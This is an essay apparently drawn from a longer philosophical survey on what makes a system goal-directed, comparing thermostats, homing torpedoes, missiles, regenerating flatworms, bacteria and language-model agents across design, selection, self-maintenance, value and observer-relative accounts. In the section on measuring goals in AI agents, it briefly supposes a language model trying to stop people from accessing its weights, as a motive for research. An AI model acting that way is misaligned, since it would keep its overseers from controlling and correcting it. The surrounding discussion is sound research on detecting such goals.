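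Levin and Resnik accept that chemistry underlies everything the worms do, but object that knowing it did not lead anyone to these results, whereas asking what the tissue remembers did. They also suggest a more immediate criterion, which is how much an experimenter achieves with a given amount of effort and information. In one of their examples, a 24-hour stimulus caused a frog's leg to regrow over a year and a half. The experimenters did not have to direct each cell, so Levin and Resnik infer that the tissue did much of the problem-solving.

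This criterion is too generous. Dropping a match in a dry forest also produces an enormous result for very little effort, but burning down is not a goal of the forest. A better test is whether a system would reach the outcome by other means if something interfered, and Levin and Resnik themselves insist that only experiments with such interference can establish intelligence. They have better evidence of this kind. Planarians in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes.

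A critic can accept that the worms grew two heads but deny that they stored a memory of that form. The light switch has two attractors, but nobody would say that it remembers which position to be in. The octanol may similarly have moved the worms' cells from one stable electrical state to another. The second state could then make a wound grow a head simply by triggering head-building, without representing a two-headed worm.

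The normal-looking worms count partly against this critic. When a switch is flipped, it simply keeps its new position. In these worms, something that determines later growth changed while the body stayed the same, much as turning a heater's dial doesn't immediately change the room's temperature. But the altered state would be a strange plan, because it leads to one head about three times as often as two. A state close to the boundary between two basins would explain that more easily.

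Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more cautious view of goals in cells and tissues. Goal-based explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest how something might work, but they risk leaving things out. For the flatworms, "the tissue remembers two heads" was a useful hypothesis before the experiment, but afterwards it leaves out how an electrical difference becomes a head, which is what biologists most want to know.

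### Finding information is not finding a goal

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers simple dynamical systems, organisms and AI models in one framework. It proposes tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. The tests rely on interventions, in which an investigator changes something and observes what follows.

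The heater with integral control shows why finding information inside a system isn't enough to identify a goal. Its accumulated term *J* settles at 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C outside and at 1,000 watts when it is 10 °C. Anyone who measured *J* could work out the outside temperature exactly, but the heater has no goal about that temperature and no part that measures it.

An investigator can distinguish *J* from the dial by changing each one. If the investigator reduces *J* by 500 watts, the room cools, the error accumulates, and *J* climbs until the room is back at 20 °C. If the investigator turns the dial to 22 °C instead, the room warms to 22 °C and returns there after later disturbances. So changing a state that stores a goal should make the system maintain a different outcome, as changing the dial does.

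A similar problem arises with language models, even though researchers can record all their internal activity. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with an analysis of internal representations. They had a model navigate a grid to a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. An investigator who looked only at behaviour could mistake a lack of ability for a lack of a goal, which is one reason to examine the representations as well.

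If researchers can read the position of the goal square from the model's activity, they have found something like *J* or something like the dial. To find out which, they would have to alter that activity and see whether the model now heads for a different square. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such research assumes investigators can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to search for them. This is easy for a grid with one marked square, but the list for a planarian or a cat might be endless.

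### Does a thermostat's dial represent a temperature?

The dial passes the intervention test, so perhaps it is an internal representation of a goal. It stays at 20 °C when the room is at 15, so it can represent a condition that hasn't been met, and it helps to bring that condition about. Levin and Resnik call a household thermostat an agent. In the earlier *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin traces an evolutionary path from simple homeostasis through memory and anticipation to large-scale goals, which would make the thermostat's goal related to ours but much simpler.

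One might reply that the numbers on the dial are there for the user, since the thermostat works exactly as before if someone scrapes them off. In many old thermostats, the dial just moves an electrical contact towards or away from a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, and the heating is on whenever the two touch. If a faulty sensor makes the heater hold the room at 23 °C, it is also hard to say whether the dial represents 23 °C or the 20 °C printed on it. Nothing inside the thermostat settles this, though the maker's intentions would.

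In the bacterium, changing the amount of the enzyme CheR changes the activity level to which the receptors return, so the amount of CheR passes the same test as the dial. Anyone who says that the dial represents a temperature should probably also say that the amount of CheR represents an activity level.

We could accept this, and say that a state represents a goal if it fixes the outcome that the system defends. But then requiring a representation adds very little to requiring control by an error signal, and Adams and Faber's view is close to that of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Or we could require more, for example that the system can combine the state with other things it has learned. Rats that have learned separately that a push produces a food and that the food is bad seem to meet this condition. The dial doesn't, because it only shifts the temperature at which the heating comes on.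 The bacterium's enzymes and the guidance system of a homing missile don't meet it either, so under this stricter requirement, the machines that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant to include in their 1943 paper would not have goals.

Even the weaker requirement gives an odd result for a simple torpedo. Suppose it has a microphone on each side, and the difference in loudness turns the rudder towards the louder side. It steers straight when the difference is zero, but no part of it stands for zero. Now suppose an engineer adds a dial that can make the torpedo aim slightly to the left or right of the noise, and leaves the dial in the middle. The two torpedoes steer identically, but only the second has a part that could be called its stored goal. It is hard to believe that adding the dial gave the torpedo a goal. A defender of the requirement could say that the first torpedo's wiring as a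 whole represents "straight ahead", but then it is unclear how a target-seeking torpedo could fail to represent its goal.

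## Whether design, selection, self-maintenance or value must be added

A torpedo with a goal stored in its dial may still not have a goal of its own. The navy wants the ship sunk, but hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo. Some philosophers conclude that the torpedo's goal comes from its makers, and others that it has no goal at all.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the distinction behind this complaint, between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose, to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic, because it is for cutting only if someone made it or uses it to cut. An organism's purposes seem intrinsic, because it grows, reproduces and survives through its own activity. The philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

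However, a goal can come from someone else and still belong to whoever pursues it. A sheepdog drives sheep into a pen because shepherds bred and trained it to, but few people would deny that the dog is trying to get them in. So the origin of the torpedo's goal doesn't show that the torpedo lacks one. Anyone who thinks it does must say what a goal requires besides compensation for error. The main candidates are a designer's intention, a history of natural selection, self-maintenance, and a benefit to someone or something. It helps to ask separately whether each one determines what the goal is, whose goal it is, and what counts as an error in pursuing it, because it can determine one of these without the others.

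### Design

The simplest view is that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended. The best argument for this view is that it explains how a machine can make a mistake. When a heat-seeking missile steers toward a flare, all its parts are working normally, and we can call the turn a mistake only because its designers wanted it to hit aircraft.

Requiring design also helps with some odd results of the 1943 definition of a goal as a final condition. Nahas reports Taylor's objection that, under it, a roulette wheel would become purposeful if someone added a weight to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January. A design requirement excludes the clock because nobody intended it to stop then. The wheel is harder to exclude, since a cheat who weights it does intend it to stop at a certain number. That intention gives the wheel a purpose, as a cutler's gives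 a knife one, but the wheel still doesn't correct for anything, so intention isn't enough to make a machine goal-directed.

Tugby objects that appealing to the designer explains one teleological notion, a goal, by another, an intention. Nahas accepts this order of explanation and holds that the purposes of artefacts derive from the goals of agents. This is reasonable as an account of artefacts, but it fails as a general account of goals, because engineers also have goals and they have no designer.

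Another problem is that a weapon can home on victims its designers didn't intend. Suppose engineers build a torpedo to sink warships, and it follows a hospital ship whose propellers sound similar. If their intention fixes the goal, the torpedo is seeking a warship even while it follows the hospital ship through every turn. The hospital ship's captain needs to know which noises attract the torpedo, and can't learn that from the engineers' intention. It is also unclear whose intention counts if a thief steals the torpedo and fires it at a ferry. We can use design to establish who wanted an outcome and what they would call an error, but not what the torpedo is steering towards.

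### Selection, and the difference between goal and function

Organisms have no designer, but natural selection might provide a standard in place of a designer's intention. On the "selected effect" theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts.

This theory explains errors that we cannot detect from an animal's behaviour or brain. Frogs inherited snapping from ancestors that got food that way, so a frog that snaps at a pellet instead of a fly is making a mistake. The theory also explains how a stopped heart can still have the function of pumping.

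A function need not be a goal, however. Okasha, following Mayr, notes that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but that it makes no sense to ask what the antlers' goal is. One might still expect that when something has both a function and a goal, they are the same. For example, if a bird dances to attract mates, attracting mates seems to be both the function and the goal of the dance.

The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behavior can differ from its function. His example is freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Wright said the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lights. Its function, he said, is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators,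 but he accepts that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal.

Okasha does not accept Wright's further suggestion that the function can be a later consequence of the goal. If the goal leads to something that helps the animal survive, then reaching the goal helps it survive too, so we could just as well call the goal the behaviour's function. This objection may weaken the corrected example. If fish hunt plankton by sight, dim light protects the plankton by hiding them, so staying in dim light could itself be the function.

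Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Street lamps behind the beach draw them inland, where many die. The hatchlings benefit from reaching the sea, which normally lies in the same direction as the light, and not from reaching the light itself. A disturbance test with lamps suggests that they steer towards light, while their evolutionary history explains why crawling to a street lamp is a mistake. We need both facts to understand the hatchlings' behaviour.

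Selection is also a poor requirement for having a goal. Suppose a mutation makes one fish steer towards warm water and correct its course whenever a current carries it off. Selection has not yet favoured this behaviour. If the fish's descendants steer in the same way after many generations of selection, it is hard to believe that they have a goal and the first fish had none. Defenders of the system-property theory avoid this result because, as Tugby explains, they treat goal-directedness as a "here-and-now" property. On their view, selection explains how a system came to be organised as it is, but its current organisation makes it goal-directed.

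We also can't use selection to determine whose goal something is. Okasha points out that we can usually restate the goal of a behaviour as the goal of the organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer places, that is the swallow's goal in flying south. We can't always do this with functions. Pumping blood is the function of a heart, but it would be strange to call it the function of the animal.

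### Self-maintenance

The organisational account is meant to identify which system a goal belongs to without appealing to the system's designers or ancestors. Its defenders include Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, who write that for biological systems "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello 2026) sets out the account and examines how far it extends.

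It begins with a distinction between processes and constraints. Processes are physical or chemical changes. A constraint shapes a process but stays unchanged over the time the process takes. For instance, an amoeba's membrane controls what enters and leaves the cell. Over a longer period, the membrane is itself the result of a process, because the cell keeps repairing it. A set of constraints has "closure" if each one depends on at least one other in the set for its existence, and at least one other depends on it. The heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps, and the rest of the body needs both.

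A missile's seeker, computer and fins also depend on one another, but only for steering. None of them makes or repairs the others, so the account excludes missiles. It does not exclude them for being artificial, since a machine that continually rebuilt its own parts might qualify.

This gives a clear sense in which regulation matters to a mammal and not to a missile. If the kidneys stop working, the mammal dies, and the kidneys die with it. Ashby compared an organism's regulation with keeping the needles on a ship's dials within their proper ranges. Nahas similarly objects that the dials have nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. That is a little unfair, because a ship may blow up if its boiler pressure gets too high. But keeping the pressure down only prevents damage. The ship doesn't use the steam to grow new boiler plates, whereas an animal uses its food to replace its own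 cells.

The organisational account also has its own standard of error. Suppose a goat is born with two legs but survives. It is defective by the standard of its selection history, because selection favoured goats with four. Cuciniello considers a weaker standard, viability, which is closer to the organisational account and which the goat's parts meet as long as they keep it alive.

The self-maintenance account is less useful for identifying what a particular activity is directed towards. Catching a mouse and drinking cream both help to keep a cat alive, so we can't use self-maintenance to determine which the cat at the mousehole is after. Some goals also work against the individual's survival. Many Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. Defenders can extend the self-maintaining system across generations, so that spawning maintains something larger than the fish, but then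 the goal no longer belongs to the salmon alone.

Cuciniello is mainly concerned with change. In what the paper calls the minimal model, an organism maintains a stable organisation. Its materials are replaced, but the relations between its constraints stay the same. When a mammal loses one kidney, for example, the other grows and takes over its work. Cuciniello argues that this model reconciles goals with ordinary causes, because the "whole" that the parts depend on is just the network of relations between them, and nothing extra has to act on the parts. However, the model's view of goals is narrow and covers little beyond physiology.

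A caterpillar doesn't maintain its organisation for long, because it becomes a moth with different organs and needs. A tadpole breaks down its gills and tail as it grows lungs and legs. If either animal's goal were to preserve its current organisation, metamorphosis would defeat that goal.

The philosophers Bich and Derek Skillings reply with what Cuciniello calls the regulative model, in which regulation can change an organism's functions as well as stabilise them. They deny that development has intermediate stages. On their view, a tadpole is a complete self-maintaining organism with its goal in the present, and is not on its way to being a frog. This is consistent, but it means giving up what Nagel considered a clear case of goal-directedness. The philosopher Tiago Rama also points out that the tadpole's current needs don't explain why it turns into a frog.

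Laura Nuño de la Rosa raises a further difficulty about embryos. When a fertilised egg first divides, its cells don't yet form an integrated, self-maintaining whole, so self-maintenance looks like a result of development. Bich and Skillings answer that development begins only when the cells have come together into one organism. This protects the account, but it implies that development doesn't start with the fertilised egg.

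If regulation sets the organism's next goal, something must explain why it sets that goal and not another. Cuciniello notes that defenders of the account sometimes appeal to evolution. But then regulation may be setting goals "on behalf of" natural selection, and it is unclear in what sense they are the organism's own. The caterpillar's goals would come from its ancestors' history, much as the missile's come from its engineers. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that organisms help shape their own evolution, so the self-determining system could be the whole lineage. Even if that is right, an individual caterpillar had no part in what its ancestors did. Defenders of the account would do better to say that an inherited goal can still be the caterpillar's own, because its body depends on what the goal brings about.

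### Value

Bedau thinks systems like the marble in its bowl lack a goal because their settling is of no value to anything. He says something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's survival and flourishing. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a supply of water, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau says explaining this difference would take a theory of value. The organisational account could supply part of one, since a plant makes and repairs its own parts and a whirlpool doesn't.

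Bedau tests his diagnosis by imagining a creature that keeps its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls as any marble would, but its return to the bottom is now part of a goal-directed system, and Bedau thinks this is at least partly because the creature benefits. He says the same of people who use a marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is.

Both examples add more than a benefit, because they also put a creature or a person around the marble. Bedau replies that complexity alone can't make the difference, since a complicated solar system can contain a simple system that settles, and neither need have a goal. That is true, but the creature, unlike a solar system, has muscles that respond to the marble's position.

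An experiment on shrimps shows how much this connection matters. Many crustaceans have a balance organ in which grains of sand rest on sensory hairs. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl got shrimps to take up iron filings instead of sand when they moulted. When he held a magnet above them, it pulled the filings upwards, and the shrimps turned upside down. Their muscles responded to a false reading, as the servo's motor does.

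A fairer test of Bedau's diagnosis would keep this connection but remove the benefit. Suppose a robot with a marble organ comes together by accident on a lifeless planet. When the ground tilts, the marble rolls, the robot's legs shift, and the marble returns to the bottom. Nobody benefits, so on Bedau's view the robot has no goal. But it differs from a loose marble in the same way that the servo differs from the spring. Someone who thinks the servo has a goal has no reason to deny that the robot has one.

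A more familiar difficulty is that goal-directed behaviour can be harmful. A man who drinks poison believing it is medicine acts for a goal, but drinking it does him no good. Bedau allows for this in a note, saying that it can be enough for an appropriate person to believe or intend that the behaviour has value. However, relying on what someone intends brings back the problem with design, and a turtle hatchling crawling towards a street lamp presumably has no beliefs about value. We could say that crawling towards brightness benefits hatchlings under normal conditions, but we would then have to explain "normal", and the obvious explanation is the history of selection.

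Pointless goals are also a problem for the benefit condition. Someone may check a locked door twenty times while knowing that it is locked and wishing to stop. A defender could reply that each check brings some relief, but if any satisfaction at reaching a goal counts as a benefit, then every goal that someone is satisfied to reach meets the condition, and it rules out little in the human case.

Bedau's condition also doesn't support the objection that the missile has no goal because nothing matters to it. He counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use it, and a missile can likewise benefit a navy. The condition could exclude the missile only by requiring a benefit to the system itself, which would also exclude the governor. Even then, it would not identify whose goal a goal is. When a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick, the chick benefits,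 but the feeding is the warbler's activity. Value is more useful for judging errors, since it explains why feeding the cuckoo is bad for the warbler even though the warbler does it well.

### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think that none of these additions is needed. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they explain goal-directedness by a "field", a larger structure that surrounds the seeker and directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the target ship. The torpedo is persistent because the sound still reaches it after a knock, so it can correct its course. It is also plastic, since it can start from anywhere within range of the sound. Similarly, a dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line, and chemical gradients across an embryo guide the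 cells inside it.

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, use this idea to reject Aristotle's division between artefacts, whose ends come from outside, and natural things, whose ends lie within them. They hold that only direction from outside is legitimate. If they are right, the beetle's goal comes from outside it just as the torpedo's does, because something larger directs each of them.

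The surrounding sound helps explain how the torpedo finds the ship, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a log floating in the same sound doesn't turn. McShea and Babcock accept that a seeker also needs internal mechanisms, but say that a sunflower's mechanisms alone have no information about where the sun is. The sound field provides information about where the ship is, but the torpedo's wiring determines whether it approaches or flees, so we can't identify its goal from the field alone.

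A marble in a bowl is also a problem for McShea and Babcock's account. They say that a thrown ball lacks persistence because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind. The marble does return when disturbed, and gravity and the slope direct it back from anywhere on the sides, so it seems to meet all their conditions for goal-directedness. They may be willing to accept this, since they reject a sharp division between living things with goals and non-living things without them. In an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, they also write that field theory "even explains falling rocks". The thrown ball could then qualify too, if its goal were the ground instead of its original path. Their account therefore doesn't solve the equilibrium problem unless they add a condition that excludes the marble.

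Target-seeking alone provides no standard of error. Ships can tow noisemakers to draw torpedoes away. A torpedo that follows a noisemaker responds to sound in the same way as one that follows the ship, so we still need the intentions of the navy that fired it to call this a mistake.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish goal-directedness, which comes from fields outside the seeker, from self-directedness, which comes from fields inside it. They hold that a thing's degree of agency depends on the number and depth of its internal fields. A person weighing several wants would then be much more of an agent than a torpedo following a noise. This is a sensible way to distinguish the two, but a direction that comes from inside a system may not be the system's own. Some missiles steer by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The map is inside the missile,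 but the people who loaded it chose the target, and hitting it makes no difference to the missile.

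## How far the verdict depends on the observer

Whether a missile that follows a stored map gets its direction from inside or outside depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary. The choice of target came from outside if the boundary is the missile's casing, but from inside if the system includes the people who loaded the map. The 1943 paper's phrase "may be interpreted" already suggested that purpose might depend on an interpreter. An observer has to choose the boundary and which variables to record, and what the observer cares about or finds useful may also affect the verdict. This doesn't by itself show that goals exist only for observers.

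### Where the system's boundary lies

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Inés Samengo argues that a system can gain or lose a goal when we redraw its boundary. Goal-directed behaviour takes many possible initial states to a few final ones. But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe in the present fixes its past as well as its future. In such a description, two different initial states can't lead to exactly the same final state. They can converge only in a partial description, and the information about where the system started must have gone into something we left out.

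Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the molecules end up on the left. Suppose there are ten molecules and we record only which side each is on. The gas could start in any of 1,024 arrangements, and it always ends in the same one. But the demon has to keep track of what it has done. If its memory starts blank and ends up recording where each molecule began, the gas and the demon together have 1,024 possible final states, one for each initial state. We see convergence on a single state only if we leave the demon out of the description. Samengo concludes that observers produce agents by choosing what to leave out, though she adds that this also depends partly on the world.

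The argument is correct about convergence, but observers don't make the gas converge. With enough gas to measure, a pressure gauge in the left chamber would show the pressure doubling, whether or not anyone counted the demon as part of the system. The boundary determines only whether we are describing the gas alone or the gas and the demon together, and both descriptions can be true.

Samengo says it would be rather accurate to describe the gas as wanting to shrink. This seems to give the goal to the wrong thing, because the demon detects the molecules and works the door. Bourrat and Barron warn biologists against a similar mistake, giving a part a goal that belongs only to a larger whole, which they call a form of the "metonymic fallacy". To find out whether something is a candidate for having goals, they imagine isolating it and putting it back at random in its normal environment. A human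 gene fails, because a cell copies it only when it sits in the right place among the right machinery. Most organs fail too, because a surgeon would have to reconnect them carefully. Many cells would survive for a time. Most organisms pass, and so does a honeybee colony, which beekeepers routinely move.

Whether a candidate passes the test can depend on its environment. Retrotransposons, for example, are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to other places in the genome. Some encode the enzymes they need, while others depend on enzymes encoded by the first kind and pass the test only where those enzymes are present. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary, so they fix one first and then ask how the candidate would fare in it.

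The test covers only the goals of surviving and reproducing, which makes it too strict for other goals. A worker bee that loses its hive soon dies, but finding nectar still seems to be the worker's own goal. A better test for a particular goal would be to remove or disable parts and see whether the system still compensates. For example, some patients' brains stop releasing the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and they pass many litres of urine a day although their kidneys are healthy. This shows that the kidneys don't keep the blood's water steady on their own.

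This approach also helps us decide whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it, a case that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take from the physicist Niels Bohr in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. If the person is using the stick to feel their way through a dark room, taking it away makes them bump into the furniture, so the stick is part of what steers them. If they are only carrying it home for the fire, their steering doesn't depend on it. The right boundary varies with the activity, but we can find it by experiment.

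### Which changes of description preserve attractors

Even with a fixed boundary, leaving out variables can make several states look like one. Samengo mentions Edward Fredkin's work on how a reversible machine could compute AND, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three of the four input pairs (00, 01 and 10) give 0, so we can't tell from the output alone which pair the machine started with. A reversible machine must therefore keep extra "garbage" variables. In the simplest version, these are copies of the two inputs, and the four initial states lead to four different final states. If we ignore the garbage, three of the initial states seem to lead to the same final state because the output is 0 in each case, but the machine as a whole hasn't converged.

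Discarding variables can also leave us without a rule for what happens next. A pendulum at its lowest point may have stopped or may be swinging through. If we record only its position, the same state sometimes stays put and sometimes changes, so we can't define an attractor until we add its speed.

Relabelling is safer, because a change of variables preserves attractors if it pairs each old state with exactly one new state, keeps nearby states close in both directions, and doesn't change over time. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit meets these conditions. A room that returns to 20 °C also returns to 68 °F, from the same starting points.

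The requirement about time is easy to overlook, but without it a post can seem to attract blocks that never move. Suppose a stationary block sits 8 metres from the post, and we measure the distance with a ruler that doubles in length every second. The readings are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the readings for any other stationary block also fall towards zero. The two measures gave different results for the missile with *N* = 1.5 for the same reason, because the factor that converts its predicted miss into the drift of the target's bearing depends on the time left.

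A relabelling that preserves attractors may change how large their basins look. If we describe the light switch by the cube of its position, "on" is still at 1 and the boundary is still at 0. But a push from 1 to 0.5 on the old scale takes the lever halfway to the boundary on that scale and seven-eighths of the way on the new one. Observers who use different scales will agree that the lever returns, but may disagree about how close it came to the boundary. Comparisons of degree are therefore less secure than claims about which disturbances a system recovers from.

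### Our reactions and useful predictions

Okasha suggests that the things we call goal-directed may have nothing in common except our reaction to them. General biology rarely uses the term "goal-directed", though it often uses "function". The processes that philosophers group together work in very different ways, so knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't explain how a salmon finds its stream. And psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. We may group a firefly's mating display with a tadpole's metamorphosis only because both look like the work of someone with a goal in mind. Okasha leaves open the alternative that such processes share an inner representation of the goal state.

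He is right that the class is very mixed, but some explanations apply to more than one case. Late correction explains why a torpedo swings more and more widely and, if Rosenblueth and his colleagues were right, why a patient's hand does the same on the way to his mouth. The psychological bias is also weak evidence by itself, because people who mistakenly see faces in clouds also correctly see them on other people.

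Bedau considers a related way to exclude the marble, which is to say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an appropriate interest in it. He objects that there would then be no goals without humans, and that undiscovered organisms presumably have goals. A marble also wouldn't have a goal just because someone cared very much whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl.

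These objections are convincing if a thing is goal-directed only when somebody actually takes an interest in it. A defender could answer the first two by saying that a thing is goal-directed if it *would* produce the right reaction in an observer, just as a flower that nobody has seen is red because it would look red. The defender would then have to say which observers count, since a small child may think that the moon is following her. Bedau's appeal to value doesn't settle the matter, because he accepts that anyone who thinks we project values onto the world might have to say that we project goals too.

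The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is whether treating something as having goals predicts its behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) had discussed systems that we can explain and predict in this way ten years earlier. *True Believers* holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs.

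Dennett doesn't think this makes belief a matter of opinion. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and it fails. Attributing goals can lead to wrong predictions too. Samengo imagines a Maxwell's demon that takes weekends off, and on those days "the gas wants to shrink" would predict the wrong behavior. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep may eat it. Anyone who assumes that everything the ant does serves its own survival will fail to predict the climb.

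*The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University teaching page, reproduces a passage in which Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index from the movements of particles, without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss the patterns in what people do, so our beliefs don't exist only for observers with our limitations. This seems right. What else an observer can calculate affects whether the intentional stance is worth using, but not whether its predictions are correct.

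Dennett's stance works for too many things. He applies it to clams, thermostats, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician told him "wants" to find the best way to ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a stricter condition: we should explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if this unites episodes that no single mechanism explains. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule already covers the behaviour. But if it gets food in many ways and in response to many different signals, its movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food.

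Bennett's condition excludes the thermostat, and whether an animal meets it is a fact about the animal. The condition also seems to exclude a simple homing torpedo, because one rule connecting sound to the rudder covers every turn the torpedo makes. It is therefore a better condition for having wants than for having goals in the 1943 sense.

### Measuring goals in AI agents

Researchers would like to measure a language model's goals, for instance to find out whether it is trying to stop people from getting access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that no such measure can be objective.

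One behavioural measure, from Matt MacDermott and his colleagues, counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it makes the best choices for that goal. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze has no cheese, or has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good, so wandering scores the same as searching. MacDermott and his colleagues show that the score is zero when the system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse can affect the outcome may depend on how we set up the model.

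It is also unclear exactly what the mouse wants. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. With two mice, the best move for one may depend on what the other is about to do, and calculating it soon becomes impractical unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the mice reason.

Other measures are meant to detect goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal states, and that some goals may lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A second program, which they trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance.

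This experiment shows less than the paper suggests. A network's weights determine how it sorts things, so running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned. The program's failure shows only that this way of reading the weights didn't work, and the weights may still have contained the information. The behavioural cases are more persuasive, but many come from watching without interfering. Replacing the cheese with something yellow and inedible would help show what the mouse is after.

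Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions, but they would rather simulate many agents together and watch for features such as persistence. They thus seem to concede that an observer can find at least persistence in a system.

### From a chosen description to "no fact"

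Abel and colleagues argue more generally that to decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, a way of telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They call these choices a "reference frame", regard them as arbitrary, and conclude that agency is relative to a frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the objection that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not of the system.

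A verdict that depends on the observer isn't necessarily a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, but both speeds are facts, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a precise definition of their frames or a rule for converting between them. But we can already do something similar for boundaries, since anyone who knows how the demon works can explain why the gas converges without it and doesn't converge with it.

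Once we fix the boundary and the variables, we can test many of the supposedly arbitrary verdicts. Abel and colleagues say that we could describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We could test this by painting the rock to look like a loaf of bread and seeing whether it does anything to counteract the disguise. They also say that we could describe a broken thermostat as having the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. Suppose the heating is stuck at 2,000 watts. In the room described earlier, a thermometer would then read 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside but 30 °C when it is 10 °C outside. With the integral-control heater, it would read 20 °C on both days.

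Sometimes the choice between two descriptions is only a choice of words. A torpedo's rudder moves whenever the sound of the ship shifts, but the rule connecting sound to rudder never changes. We can call the torpedo adaptive because its rudder moves in response to the sound, or non-adaptive because its rule is fixed, and we will expect the same behavior from it either way.

The observer's interests can also affect the verdict after the boundary and variables are fixed. Investigators who assume different warheads may disagree about whether the missile's 25-metre miss counts as a success, but they can still agree on how much of the error it corrected.
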